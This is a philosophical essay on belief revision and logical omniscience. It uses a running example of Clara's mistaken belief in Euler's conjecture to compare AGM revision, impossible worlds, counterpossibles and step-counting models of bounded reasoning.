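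Kocurek adds operators for belief and counterfactual conditionals, which makes hyperlogic a natural setting for changes of logic. One could rank pairs of a world and an interpretation by plausibility, as Grove ranked worlds, and describe Brouwer as moving from classical pairs to non-classical ones. Hyperlogic supplies the language for this but not the method of revision. It also represents each logic as a way of interpreting the same symbols, which fits Quine's view that people who disagree about logic use their words differently, so it doesn't resolve his worry.

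Hyperlogic helps less with the example of Clara's fifth powers. She and her friend agree about what "not" and "or" mean and about which inferences are valid. She wasn't using a strange logic or a strange multiplication, so moving to another interpretation wouldn't explain how she could believe E.

### Extending the concept of number

Some changes in mathematics affect concepts rather than logic. In *Conceptual Revolutions* (1992), the philosopher Paul Thagard argued that the larger changes of this kind are not just changes of belief. "Branch jumping" moves a thing from one part of a classification to another, as when astronomers began to count the Earth as a planet. "Tree switching" changes the principle behind the whole classification, as when biologists began to classify species by descent. Park (2010), in *Belief revision vs. conceptual change in mathematics*, notes that belief revision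 theorists hardly responded to Thagard, although Gärdenfors and Rott had conceded that their theory dealt only with "small changes like those occurring in normal science".

Park examines the question for mathematics, where the case against Thagard looks stronger. If a theory's basic terms get their meaning from its axioms, then the only way to change the concept of number is to change the axioms, which is a change of belief. Park finds that conceptual change and belief revision interact closely in the historical extensions of the number system, a more moderate conclusion than Thagard's.

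Mathematicians once believed that no number has a negative square. Revising by "some number has the square −1" would remove that belief and some axioms. The usual axioms for "greater than" imply that squares are never negative, so mathematicians who accepted the new numbers had to give up ordering all numbers in the usual way, but they kept the laws of addition and multiplication. AGM was designed for this sort of problem, choosing which axioms to keep.

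But the old belief is still true of the numbers that people had in mind when they held it. Mathematicians now express it by saying that no real number has a negative square. They needed the word "real" to say this, and AGM, whose language is fixed, has no operation for adding a word or restating an old belief in new terms.

The same thing could happen to Clara before she hears of C. Suppose she studies the real numbers and starts to call the fifth power of any real number a "fifth power". Every positive real number is then a fifth power, including 4. Since 1⁵ + 1⁵ + 1⁵ + 1⁵ = 4, the sentence E is now false, and she can see that without a computer. She has not changed her mind about Euler's conjecture, which concerns whole numbers. AGM would record only that she has given up E.

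## Adding impossible worlds to the model of revision

Neither a different logic nor a different concept of number explains Clara's belief in E. In Grove's model, she can believe E without believing everything only if E is true at some world, but E is not true at any possible world. The most direct repair is to add some impossible worlds and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

### Kinds of impossible world

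An impossible world is a way things could not be, treated in a model as an additional world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* (2009) lists four definitions. The broadest covers any way things could not have been. The other three require, respectively, that a law of the correct logic fails there, that a law of classical logic fails, and that some contradiction is true. A world where C is false fits the broadest definition. Whether it fits the others depends on what else is true there, because no law of logic has to fail if an axiom of arithmetic is false too. Tanaka and Sandgren (2024), in *The Many Faces of Impossibility*, ask what is characteristically impossible about such worlds, but for belief revision it matters more how much logic holds in them.

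In *Impossible Worlds Are Here to Stay*, Berto (2026) distinguishes two kinds of impossible worlds. FDE worlds obey the four-valued logic FDE, so E and ¬E can both be true at one, but if "E and R" is true there, so is E. Open worlds obey no rule of consequence. Every sentence gets its own truth value, as if it were atomic, so "E and R" can be true at an open world where E is not.

Some worlds fall in between. Nicholas Rescher and Robert Brandom built impossible worlds by combining possible ones. If someone is 1.70 metres tall in one world and 1.90 metres tall in another, both claims are true in the combined world, but their conjunction is not. Anything that follows from a single truth there is also true, but a conclusion that depends on truths from different original worlds may not be.

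Impossible worlds are less extravagant than they may seem, because most philosophers think of worlds as representations, such as sets of sentences, and a set of sentences can contain E without affecting arithmetic. Grove's worlds were already maximal consistent sets of sentences. Nolan (1997), in *Impossible Worlds*, argues that anyone who accepts those sets probably accepts inconsistent and incomplete ones as well. Impossible worlds are a serious problem for David Lewis's view that possible worlds are concrete universes like our own. Nolan points out that if something in such a universe literally is a swan and literally is not, then a contradiction is literally true. Lewis rejected impossible worlds, although Takashi Yagisawa later defended concrete ones.

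### Revision over arbitrary worlds

Grove's method doesn't require the worlds to be possible. Delgrande, Peppas and Woltran, in *General Belief Revision* (2018), wanted to use AGM revision with computer languages that lack a full "not" or "or", and they looked for the least that it needs. They assume a language, whose sentences may have any structure or none, and a finite set of at least two worlds, about whose nature they assume nothing. They also assume a function that gives, for each sentence p, the set [p] of worlds where p is true. Consequence is then defined from the worlds:

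Cn(X) = the set of sentences true at every world where all of X is true

The agent then revises as in Grove's model, by moving to the most plausible p-worlds. Delgrande and colleagues prove that the operations defined this way are exactly those that satisfy the AGM revision postulates and one further postulate, which rules out circular rankings. The order must also ensure that, for any p, some set of sentences is true at exactly the most plausible p-worlds. Classical propositional logic guarantees both the further postulate and this condition when the language has finitely many atomic sentences, which is why AGM never had to state them.

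One more assumption matters for impossible worlds, namely that for any two worlds, each makes true some sentence that the other does not. Without it, a modeller could admit the explosion world, where every sentence is true. That world would belong to [K] for every belief set K and to [p] for every p, so Clara would never have to leave her innermost sphere. She would just add whatever she learned to her beliefs, and she could never drop E. The assumption excludes the explosion world, but also less bizarre cases, such as an FDE world that has all the truths of another world and some more. The theorem therefore covers many collections of impossible worlds but not all of them.

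Delgrande and colleagues leave contraction aside. Grimaldi, Martinez and Rodriguez (2026), in *An Abstract Worlds Semantic Framework for Belief Change Operators*, include it, and they begin without any language. There is only a set I of worlds. The agent's state is a set A of worlds, and a claim is the set B of worlds where it is true. To give up the claim, she adds worlds to her state:

A ÷ B = A ∪ σ(A, B)

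Here σ picks worlds outside both A and B, so the claim B is false at every world she adds. Their version of Success requires that if B is not all of I, then A ÷ B is not contained in B. Contraction can therefore fail only for a claim that is true at every world the modeller has included.

With arithmetic in Cn, every theorem was such a claim. Adding one suitable impossible world is enough to change that. The axioms Z, the four-colour theorem F and the weather claim R are true at every world in the 1890 mathematician's state. When he hears that Kempe's proof fails, he adds a world where Z and R are true and F is not. He then has no opinion about F but still believes Z and R.

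The model can accommodate Brouwer too. He needs a world where some instance of "p or ¬p" fails although ¬¬(p or ¬p) is true. FDE rules out such worlds, but some open worlds meet this condition.

However, impossible worlds don't solve the problem with Recovery. As in AGM, contraction adds only worlds where the claim is false, so a false report that somebody has proved E would still restore Clara's belief in Euler's full conjecture.

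Grimaldi and colleagues also work out when their operations carry over to beliefs stated in sentences. A belief set must be able to describe the new set of worlds. If "or" works classically at every world, any two describable sets combine into a describable set. This can fail with open worlds. For example, if only E is true at one world and only R is true at another, the two worlds have no truths in common, so the corresponding belief set is empty and describes every world rather than just these two.

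### Clara's four worlds

A small model is enough for Clara's change of mind. It has two possible worlds and two impossible ones.

| World | Kind | C | E | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | possible | true | false | true |
| w₂ | possible | true | false | false |
| i₁ | impossible | false | true | true |
| i₂ | impossible | true | true | true |

At first, her single most plausible world is i₁. She believes E, R and ¬C, and believing ¬C is reasonable because it is a direct instance of E. She doesn't believe that it is dry. Ben, who thinks that 91 is prime and that it is dry, would start from a different impossible world, so the two no longer have the same beliefs.

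Her friend then shows her C, which is true at w₁, w₂ and i₂. What she believes next depends on which of these worlds she finds most plausible.

| Most plausible C-worlds | Her new beliefs |
|---|---|
| w₁ | C, ¬E and R |
| w₁ and i₂ | C and R, with no opinion about E |
| i₂ | C, E and R |
| w₁ and w₂ | C and ¬E, with no opinion about the rain |

She can drop E, suspend judgement about it, believe both E and C, or correct her mistake but lose her belief about the weather. All four outcomes satisfy the AGM postulates for revision. Her starting beliefs and the new information are the same in each case, so the outcome depends only on the plausibility order.

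This flexibility is useful for describing people. Someone who sees the equation in a puzzle book and doesn't think of Euler might well end up in the third row. But Clara has noticed that C is an exception to E, and nothing in the model explains why she should be in the first row rather than the third.

The impossible worlds in this example also add less than their name suggests. If E and C are atomic sentences, neither i₁ nor i₂ breaks a law of propositional logic. Both are maximal sets of sentences consistent in that logic, which is all that Grove required of worlds. A fuller model would include all eight combinations of C, E and R, and Cn would then be ordinary propositional logic. The model is therefore AGM with mathematics left out of Cn. The modeller still has to stipulate the connection between C and E, this time by making w₁ more plausible than i₂.

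By Delgrande and colleagues' definition, a sentence follows from X only if it is true at every world where X is true, so adding worlds can remove consequences but not create them. The choice of worlds therefore determines the consequence operation, Cn. Since AGM requires only that Cn include classical propositional logic, adding impossible worlds takes the theory beyond AGM only if some of those worlds violate that logic.

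### Ordering the worlds

Nolan proposed that every possible world is nearer to the actual world than any impossible world is, a general rule known as the Strangeness of Impossibility Condition. He was writing about similarity between worlds, which philosophers use to evaluate conditionals. For example, someone who says he could not walk without legs ignores worlds where walking is a mathematical operation.

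The condition would be a mistake as a rule about plausibility. An agent's most plausible worlds would always be possible ones, so everyone would believe every mathematical truth. If Clara revised by E, which is false in every possible world, an impossible world such as i₁ would become her most plausible one, and her new order would break the condition. If every belief state had to meet the condition, neither Clara nor Euler could ever believe E. To follow the rule, an agent would first have to know which worlds were possible, and in 1965 that would have meant knowing whether Euler was right.

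A defender could apply the condition only outside the innermost sphere. Clara may then start at i₁, and when she learns C she moves to a possible world and drops E, as she should. But suppose she instead sees that it is dry. Let i₃ be a world like i₁ except that it is dry there. The condition makes w₂ more plausible than i₃, so she moves to w₂, where C is true and E is false, and gives up Euler's conjecture just because she saw that it is dry. In a fuller model, she would also correct all her other mathematical mistakes.

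To keep E when she learns about the weather, she has to find i₃ more plausible than w₂. To drop E when she learns C, she has to find w₁ more plausible than i₂. This order does both:

1. i₁
2. w₁ and i₃
3. w₂ and i₂

Possible and impossible worlds have to be mixed, and whether a world is possible tells us very little about where it belongs.

Nolan had doubts about the condition even for conditionals. He imagines that experts come to find Brouwer's kind of logic much more satisfactory than classical logic, and that it leads them to breakthroughs they would otherwise have missed. He then asks whether Brouwer's kind of logic would turn out to be correct. Under the condition, a classical logician has to say no, because classical logic is still correct in the nearest possible worlds with those breakthroughs. Nolan thinks an undogmatic person might say yes. He allows that the example may be about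 evidence rather than similarity, but that would make it more relevant to belief revision, which is entirely about evidence.

Other philosophers have offered counterexamples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an impossible world just like ours, except that a man's T-shirt is both white all over and black all over. This world looks more familiar than a possible world with very different laws of physics. In *Could Have and Would Have*, Nathan Salmón challenges the condition with a different kind of world, one that is logically and mathematically possible.

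The encyclopedia also describes a way of ranking impossible worlds by nearness. Worlds where only "necessarily" and "possibly" break their usual logical rules are nearer than worlds where "and" and "or" do. This seems sensible, but Clara's worlds don't differ in this respect, so we can't use it to choose between w₁ and i₂.

One might instead rank worlds by how obvious their mistakes are, but a modeller who excludes every world with an obvious mistake also excludes i₁, and with it Clara's belief in E. The mistake at i₂ is glaring, because a general claim is true there together with a known exception. The mistake at i₁ seems well hidden, but if the axioms of arithmetic are true there, at least one of the short steps from the axioms to C fails, and anyone who looked at that step alone would see the mistake.

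### Open worlds and the opposite triviality

Proposals differ on how many impossible worlds a modeller should admit. Nolan suggests that for every claim that cannot be true, there is an impossible world where it is true. Graham Priest holds the stronger view that for any two different sentences, there is a world where one is true and the other is not. There is then a world where "E and R" is true but E is not. This view is close to admitting every set of sentences as a world.

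Consequence then disappears. Let X be any set of sentences and let q be a sentence outside it. One of the open worlds makes exactly the members of X true, and q is not true there, so q doesn't follow from X. Hence

Cn(X) = X

Suppose Clara believes E, R and "E and R", and wants to give up E. Since only E itself now implies E, partial meet contraction has just one remainder to consider:

K ⊥ E = { {R, "E and R"} }

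The selection function has only one option, so Clara stops believing E but still believes "E and R". Worlds give the same answer if the distance between two worlds is the number of sentences on which they differ, because the nearest world without E differs from her beliefs only on E.

Revision is no better, because she still believes E after learning C. Under the Levi identity, she removes ¬C, if it is on her list, and then adds C. Nothing else changes.

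If every open world is admitted, giving up a claim removes only that sentence. This is trivial in the opposite way to having arithmetic in Cn, where accepting one false claim about numbers brought in every sentence of the language. Clara can now believe E without believing everything, and she can withdraw it and keep her belief about the rain. But she also keeps everything she believed because of E, and she misses the simplest consequences of what she believes. Even a belief base did better, because deleting E from it also meant deleting "E and R", which implies E.

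The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Mark Jago's worry that impossible worlds with no logical structure are no real improvement on an arbitrary list of sentences. Timothy Williamson attacks the idea that the content of a claim is a set of open worlds. Berto, who wrote a book on impossible worlds with Jago, says that they explicitly rejected this idea.

A supporter of open worlds can admit all of them and place the silly ones far away. Nolan expects the nearest impossible worlds to be fairly well behaved, with isolated glitches. If a world with "E and R" but without E is very implausible, Clara will pass over it and give up both sentences. This works, but the plausibility order now has to do everything that Cn did, ranking worlds correctly for every conjunction, conditional and calculation that a competent person would get right. Twenty sentences already give more than a million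 open worlds to rank, and a suitable order can produce almost any answer the modeller wants, which Williamson would call overfitting. Delgrande and colleagues' theorem also doesn't apply, since many open worlds have all the truths of another world and more.

### Counterpossibles

Philosophers first needed an ordering of impossible worlds for conditionals. On the standard account, from Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, "if A were true, B would be true" is true when B is true at the nearest possible worlds where A is true. A counterpossible is a conditional whose "if" part could not have been true. Since A is then true at no possible world, the conditional is true on this account whatever B is. Williamson defends this result, known as the vacuity view.

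When Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted the APSP hypothesis, that no algorithm for all-pairs shortest paths has an exponent below 3, they turned a good deal of computer science into counterpossibles. One theorem that rested on it concerns tree edit distance, the cheapest way to turn one branching diagram into another by inserting, deleting and relabelling its nodes. According to the theorem, which appears among their references, no algorithm for this has an exponent below 3 unless one for APSP does. Compare two conditionals:

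- If the APSP hypothesis were true, tree edit distance would have no algorithm with an exponent below 3.
- If the APSP hypothesis were true, tree edit distance would have such an algorithm.

The hypothesis is false in every possible world, so on the vacuity view both conditionals are true. Yet a computer scientist would accept the first and reject the second. She can be right if we add impossible worlds, because the theorem presumably still holds at the nearest worlds where the hypothesis is true, which makes the first conditional true and the second false.

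Defenders of the vacuity view have a good reply. The theorem's proof provides a reduction, a method that would turn any sufficiently fast algorithm for tree edit distance into a fast one for APSP. It is an ordinary truth about algorithms that this method works, and the refutation of the hypothesis doesn't change that. So computer scientists can keep what they learned without using any counterpossibles.

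Nolan, who rejects the vacuity view, makes a similar concession about proofs by contradiction. Such a proof starts from an impossible assumption, but a good one differs from nonsense because each step is obviously valid, and we don't need impossible worlds to explain that difference.

The reply is weaker when the conditional goes beyond mathematics. Nolan's example is Thomas Hobbes, who tried to square the circle, which is impossible. If Hobbes had secretly succeeded, sick children in the mountains of South America would not have cared. This conditional seems true, and it seems false that they would have been delighted, even though no proof leads from a squared circle to the feelings of children. Similarly, if 3SUM had needed about n² steps, Bill Gasarch would not have had to withdraw his opinion about it. On the vacuity view, it is also true that he would have had to withdraw it.

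Rejecting the vacuity view means giving up the usual principle that if B is true at every possible world where A is, then B would be true if A were. This principle makes every counterpossible true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Williamson treats the loss of such principles as an argument for vacuity. Berto, French and colleagues (2018) disagree in *Williamson on Counterpossibles*. Rejecting vacuity doesn't require giving up classical logic. French, Girard and Ripley (2022), in *Classical counterpossibles*, present four theories that keep it. Two of them allow no vacuously true counterfactuals, and the other two allow them only when the "if" part is inconceivable as well as impossible.

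Supposing a claim is also different from believing it. A computer scientist who accepts the refutation no longer finds any world plausible where the APSP hypothesis is true, but she can still say what would follow if it were. She therefore needs two orderings of worlds, one by plausibility for revising her beliefs and one by similarity for supposing claims she rejects.

Conditionals of this kind can help her see which of her beliefs rested on the hypothesis, but what she should believe instead depends on how the problems are connected. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) cites earlier work on problems about paths, matrices and triangles that are equivalent to APSP, meaning that if any one of them has an algorithm with an exponent below 3, they all do. She should now believe that all of these problems have such an algorithm, where before she believed that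 none did. A one-way theorem like the one about tree edit distance gives her no reason to make the same change.

Nolan uses counterpossibles to define a theory's commitments as its explicit claims, together with whatever would be the case if those claims were true. Frege accepted the theory that every condition has a class. This theory is committed to a class of all classes that are not members of themselves. It is not committed to Nolan's being a radioactive motorcycle, although that follows from it in classical logic.

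This notion is much narrower than Levi's, on which Clara's belief in E, together with arithmetic, committed her to every sentence of the language. On Nolan's account, her belief could commit her to the claim that searching for four such powers would waste time, without committing her to "7 is even". Levi's defence of AGM would be more convincing if it used commitments like these. But they depend on which impossible E-worlds are nearest, and Nolan offers no general method for working that out. He thinks people judge similarity between worlds better than they can explain it.

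## Agents who miss some consequences but not the obvious ones

David Lewis rejected impossible worlds, but he admitted that he could reason about impossible situations. In a letter to Graham Priest, published in 2004, he said that these situations were subtly impossible, and that he went about "rejecting suppositions that lead fairly to blatant impossibilities". He found Priest's paraconsistent logic a bit off the topic, because it is a way of reasoning about blatant impossibilities. Lewis agreed that impossible worlds would have many uses if one could tell the subtle ones from the blatant ones, but he didn't understand how to do that.

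Clara's case depends on the same distinction, because believing E was a subtle mistake but believing both E and C would be a blatant one. A theory that allowed the subtle mistake and ruled out the blatant one would let her hold a false mathematical belief and still count as logically competent.

### Counting steps

Bjerring, in *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience*, draws the line by counting inferences. A set of sentences is blatantly inconsistent if it contains some sentence and its negation, or if one application of an inference rule is enough to produce such a pair. An inconsistent set that needs more steps is subtly inconsistent. Two of his examples use modus ponens:

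- {p, p → q, ¬q} is blatantly inconsistent, because one step gives q.
- {p, q, p → (q → r), ¬r} is subtly inconsistent, because the first step gives only q → r, and it takes a second to reach r.

A modeller who finds a limit of one step too strict can allow two or three. The length of a statement is a poor substitute for the number of steps. Goldbach's conjecture fits on one line, but neither it nor its negation is blatantly inconsistent.

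Bjerring's definition covers only propositional logic, but we can extend it to Clara's case with the simple rules from the discussion of belief bases. The set {E, C} is then blatantly inconsistent. The set {A, E}, where A is again her axioms of arithmetic, is subtly inconsistent because her sum takes 23 steps and recognising the exception takes one more.

### Bjerring's theorem

It seems that a modeller could now keep the subtly impossible worlds and throw out the blatant ones. Bjerring proves that this is harder than it looks. Call a world partial if it leaves some sentence undecided, so that neither the sentence nor its negation is true there. No collection of worlds meets all three of these conditions:

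1. It contains impossible worlds.
2. It contains no partial worlds.
3. It contains no blatantly impossible worlds.

A world that is neither partial nor blatantly impossible contains, for every sentence, either that sentence or its negation, but not both. It also obeys the truth table for "if", so it contains p → q exactly when it lacks p or contains q. A world that broke this rule would contain {p, p → q, ¬q}, or it would contain ¬(p → q) together with either ¬p or q. All of these combinations are blatantly inconsistent, since Bjerring lets agents infer both p and ¬q from ¬(p → q) in one step.

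We can call each atomic sentence true if the world contains it and false if it doesn't. Because the world follows the truth tables everywhere, every longer sentence in it is also true. The world is therefore consistent, and so it is a possible world. So an impossible world without gaps must contain a blatant inconsistency.

The problem appears in the second example above, {p, q, p → (q → r), ¬r}, whose inconsistency is subtle because the set leaves q → r undecided. In a world without gaps, q → r must be either true or false. If it is true, it clashes with q and ¬r. If it is false, it clashes with p and p → (q → r). Either way, one step exposes the contradiction.

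The same thing happens in arithmetic. Suppose A and E are both true at a world without gaps. That world must contain either 27 × 27 = 729 or its negation, and likewise for every later line of Clara's sum. If it contains the negation of any line, a single multiplication or addition exposes the mistake. If it contains every line, C is true there alongside E. Bjerring's proof doesn't cover arithmetic, but he thinks similar results are likely for stronger logics.

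If no world has gaps, ranking the blatantly impossible worlds as too implausible for Clara ever to take seriously removes every impossible world from her serious possibilities. She then believes every logical truth again, even though the model still contains those worlds.

### The collapse argument

Partial worlds escape the theorem, so suppose we admit them. We could then try to secure competence by requiring every world to contain the obvious consequences of whatever is true there. Bjerring and Skipper, in *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*, show that this fails even for partial worlds. They call a consequence trivial if the agent can reach it in at most n steps with the rules she has. With n = 1, their argument runs as follows:

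1. Suppose a proof leads from some premises to a conclusion q, and each line follows from earlier ones by one application of a rule.
2. Let w be a world where all the premises are true, along with everything that follows in one step from the truths at w.
3. The first line of the proof follows from the premises in one step, so it is true at w.
4. The second line follows in one step from the premises and the first line, which are all true at w, so it is true at w too.
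5. The same reasoning applies to each later line, so q is true at w.

Closing a world under one-step inference therefore closes it under proofs of any length. Clara's calculation of 27⁵ is a short example:

- 27 × 27 = 729
- 729 × 27 = 19,683
- 19,683 × 27 = 531,441
- 531,441 × 27 = 14,348,907

If A is true at w, then so is the first line, followed in turn by the second, third and fourth. After sixteen more multiplications and three additions, C is true at w too, and one further step gives ¬E. If all of Clara's worlds were like w, she would have believed that Euler was wrong before her friend said anything.

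The argument also works without worlds. Anyone who believes the axioms and every obvious consequence of her beliefs also believes ¬E. This remains true if a consequence counts as obvious when it takes up to ten steps to derive, rather than one. The ten-step operator for belief bases avoided the collapse only because it did not use Clara's ten-step conclusions as premises for ten more steps. If she isn't omniscient, she must not yet believe some obvious consequence of her beliefs, and a test of competence has to allow for that.

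### Jago on where belief gives out

Mark Jago accepts this result. Bjerring and Skipper quote his remark that such "epistemic oversights are bizarre, but we know they must exist". He tries to remove the bizarreness by holding that it is never determinate which obvious consequence an agent has missed. He compares the problem to a row of colour samples that runs from red to orange in tiny steps, where nobody can say where the red stops. Similarly, Clara clearly believes A and clearly doesn't believe ¬E. Her belief stops somewhere along the 24 steps, but on Jago's view nobody can rightly say of any particular line that she missed it.

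Bjerring and Skipper reply with a simple program. It believes only p₁, p₁ → p₂, p₂ → p₃ and so on, and it can apply modus ponens just once. Its only trivial consequence is p₂. Since the program isn't omniscient, it must have missed something obvious, so we know it has missed p₂. Jago could object that the program is too artificial to count as a rational agent. Bjerring and Skipper also point out that indeterminacy doesn't explain how a competent agent can answer "yes" at once when asked about an obvious consequence she doesn't yet believe. This seems to me the better objection, because answering such questions is a large part of competence.

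They also object that if an agent answers "yes" when asked about each obvious consequence in turn, we have good evidence that she believes them all, although we know that she doesn't. This objection is weaker. On their own account, a question can prompt her to work out the answer, so her replies are poor evidence of what she believed beforehand.

Silva (2024), in *Question-relative knowledge for minimally rational agents*, doubts that Jago needed indeterminacy, since a person who misses an inference because she is tired or distracted is still rational. Silva also denies that all one-step inferences are equally compelling. Inferring "p or q" from p may require concepts a person has never had, unlike inferring p from "p and q".

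Jago's proposal concerns what an agent believes at one time and includes no operation for removing a belief. ¬E is an obvious consequence of C, so once Clara accepts C, it can't be determinate that she fails to believe ¬E. But she could satisfy that condition and still believe E.

### Worlds with gaps

Bjerring thinks partial worlds are the most promising way around his theorem. We can describe Clara's starting point with a partial world where A, E and R are true and every line of the sum is undecided. This world is not blatantly inconsistent.

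Partial worlds also help with the correction. In the earlier model with impossible worlds, only the plausibility order could prevent Clara from believing both E and C. If the modeller excludes all blatantly impossible worlds, and recognising an exception counts as one step, E and C are never true together in the remaining worlds. When Clara learns C and moves to the nearest worlds where it is true, she has to stop believing E, whatever her plausibility order. She may still lose her belief about the rain, because whether she keeps it depends on the order.

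The drawback is that at first she doesn't believe 27 × 27 = 729, and nothing in the model represents how easily she could come to believe it. Bjerring also leaves open how large the gaps may be. He considers a world where "p and q" is true and everything else is undecided. A competent agent should presumably rule it out, because she can see that p follows. But if she rules out every world that leaves open something she could prove, he expects the original problem to return. If the gaps instead stand for matters she has never thought about, she needn't fill them. Even so, a world that leaves "if p then p" undecided seems too sparse for her to take seriously.

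### Reasoning as a change of belief

Bjerring and Skipper give up the idea that a competent agent already believes the obvious consequences. She only has to be able to infer them. They write Bp for "the agent believes p", which is true when p is true at every world she considers possible, and ⟨n⟩Bp for "the agent believes p after some n steps of reasoning". The definition of ⟨n⟩Bp has three parts:

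- An n-expansion of an impossible world w is an impossible world that contains every truth at w, plus any number of sentences that follow from those truths within n steps.
- A possible world is its own only n-expansion, because it already contains all its consequences.
- ⟨n⟩Bp is true if we can replace each world the agent considers possible with one of its n-expansions in such a way that p is true at all the replacements.

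Suppose Clara believes E, E → W and W → V, where W is again "searching for four such powers would waste time" and V is "I will do something else this evening". She hasn't combined these beliefs. She also believes that it is raining, and she doesn't know whether the library is open (L), so she considers two worlds possible.

| Steps | True at the first world | True at the second world | Clara believes |
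|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | E, E → W, W → V, R, L | E, E → W, W → V, R, ¬L | E, E → W, W → V, R |
| 1 | the same, and W | the same, and W | the same, and W |
| 2 | the same, and V | the same, and V | the same, and V |

BV and ⟨1⟩BV are false, but ⟨2⟩BV is true. If someone asks Clara whether she will do something else this evening, she can work out that she will. Bjerring and Skipper prove more generally that if q follows from an agent's beliefs within n steps, ⟨n⟩Bq is true. Step counts are added together, so if Clara can reach p in one step and p → q in two, she can reach q in four, including one for modus ponens.

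Silva reports Berto and Jago's objection that Bjerring and Skipper's account describes what an agent may come to believe, when we want to know what she will come to believe. Bjerring and Skipper do have an operator for what she believes no matter which n steps she takes, but she could use those steps to repeat what she already believes, so the operator covers only her existing beliefs. This doesn't matter much for competence, which depends on what an agent can do.

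A worse problem for revision is that reasoning never removes a belief, because an expansion keeps every truth of the original world. Clara's long calculation adds C to her beliefs and the next step adds ¬E, but she still believes E. Bjerring and Skipper acknowledge that an agent may find she has contradictory beliefs, but leave open how she would react. A modeller can add a rule of explosion, which lets Clara infer "Paris is in Peru" in a few steps, or choose paraconsistent rules, which let her tolerate the contradiction, but she keeps E either way.

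### Realising that a world is impossible

Mai (2023), in *Realizing impossibilities*, treats reasoning as deleting worlds. When an agent realises p, she deletes every impossible world where p is not true. Someone who knows "p and q" needn't already know p, but she will know p once she realises it. The logic needs no inference rules and no choice of expansions, which makes it much simpler than Bjerring and Skipper's.

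This simplicity removes the difference between obvious and remote consequences, which the logic was supposed to capture. Mai proves that a single realisation is enough for knowledge of any logical truth that isn't itself about knowledge or realisation, however long its shortest proof.

Mai writes about knowledge, but we can try the same operation on belief. Deleting a world doesn't make any ordinary sentence false at the worlds that remain, so beliefs about ordinary matters can only accumulate. Suppose Clara considers just one world possible, where E is true and C is not. When she realises C, she deletes that world, has none left, and so believes everything. If she had also considered a world possible where E and C are both true, she would keep it and believe both. She never falls back on a world where Euler was wrong, because the model doesn't include any less plausible worlds.

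### Costs, and a ranking to fall back on

In *Steps out of Logical Omniscience*, Solaki (2017) replaces the fixed limit of n steps with limits on resources such as time and memory. Each inference rule uses some of these resources, and the agent can apply a rule only if she has enough left. In one example, the agent has 5 units of time and 10 of memory. She knows ¬¬p and p → q, and she needs three steps to reach "p and q".

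| Step | Cost (time, memory) | Left afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Infer p from ¬¬p | 3, 1 | 2, 9 |
| Infer q from p and p → q | 2, 2 | 0, 7 |
| Infer "p and q" | 2, 2 | not enough time |

Limited memory gives a better reason for a cut-off than an arbitrary limit of ten steps. Clara may run out of memory halfway through the sum if she does it in her head, but finish it easily with a pencil. In another case, she never reaches the conclusion, although she has plenty of memory left. Solaki leaves it to empirical research to measure how much of a person's resources reasoning actually uses.

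Budgets alone don't remove beliefs, but Solaki also builds a version in which worlds are ranked by plausibility and the agent believes whatever is true at the most plausible ones. Applying a rule extends the worlds that are at least as plausible as the actual one. If one of these worlds can't be extended, the agent has discovered that it is impossible and deletes it.

This works well for Clara with the order that gave the right results in the earlier model. That order put i₁, where E is true and C is false, ahead of w₁ (the actual world, where it is raining) and i₃ (the dry version of i₁). Suppose A is true at all three worlds, and i₁ and i₃ leave the lines of the sum undecided. As Clara calculates, each new line extends i₁ and i₃, until the last addition gives C. But ¬C is already true at both. Solaki doesn't allow a world to contain a sentence and its negation, so on the natural reading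 both worlds are eliminated. The most plausible world is now w₁, so Clara believes C, ¬E and R. Her own reasoning has removed a belief, and she still believes that it is raining.

*The Logic of Fast and Slow Thinking* (Solaki, Berto and Smets, 2019) combines a ranking of this kind with psychologists' distinction between fast, automatic and slow, deliberate thinking. Fast thinking uses no resources. When an agent takes in new information p from a source she mostly trusts, she moves all the p-worlds above the others and otherwise leaves the order alone. In slow thinking, she applies inference rules one at a time, which uses up resources. The paper's example of a slow task is working out 19 × 26.

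The distinction explains how Clara differs from the reader who comes across C in a puzzle book, which the plausibility order alone could not. His fast response may leave a world where C and E are both true at the top of his ranking, in which case he believes both. If slow steps delete worlds as they do in Solaki's thesis, he needs only one more step to delete that world, which is to notice, as Clara has, that C is an exception to E.

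The deletions are permanent, which could cause trouble when a proof turns out to be wrong. If mathematicians had accepted Kempe's proof in 1879 by deleting every world where the four-colour theorem fails, they would have had no such worlds to return to when the flaw was discovered in 1890. A modeller can avoid this by treating their acceptance of the proof as a fast response to a trusted source, which only reorders the worlds. The ranking of worlds also still determines how beliefs depend on each other. Clara gives up her conclusion that searching would waste time only if it is false or undecided in at least one of the worlds she now considers most plausible.

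### Combining FDE worlds with questions

Silva doesn't use inference steps. Her worlds obey the four-valued logic FDE, so they have some structure, but FDE worlds alone would make agents omniscient in a weaker logic. Bjerring and Skipper object to all such models with the example of a program that generates classical proofs until it runs out of resources. The program reasons classically, so a weaker logic doesn't describe its limits.

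Silva's remedy is to make knowledge relative to a question. The subject matter of an atomic sentence p is the question whether p is true. This question divides worlds into those where p is true and those where ¬p is true, and excludes those where neither is true. An agent knows q relative to a question if q is true at every world she considers possible and where the question has an answer. She knows q outright if she knows it relative to at least one question.

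Suppose Goldbach's conjecture is true, and a mathematician can't rule out either of two worlds: a possible world where the conjecture is true and an impossible world where its negation is true. "Either the conjecture is true or it is not" holds at both worlds, so she knows that, but she doesn't know the conjecture. We can't distinguish the two claims using only possible worlds and subject matter, because both claims are necessary and both are about the same thing.

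Other parts of the proposal need more work. Silva wants to block the inference from p to "p or q" when q introduces a new subject, but her definition of knowledge doesn't check the subject of what the agent knows. Since "p or q" is true at every FDE world where p is, the inference still holds unless she adds that check. She also wants the worlds that answer a question to be consistent about it, but an FDE world where p is both true and false belongs to both the group for p and the group for not-p.

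If Silva added a rule to exclude such worlds, the model would fit Clara's case. When Clara asks whether C is true, she would consider only worlds that are consistent about C. Since E implies ¬C, C and E would not both be true at any of these worlds, so she could not accept C while still believing E. But Silva's model represents knowledge, which has to be true, so nobody in it could hold E.

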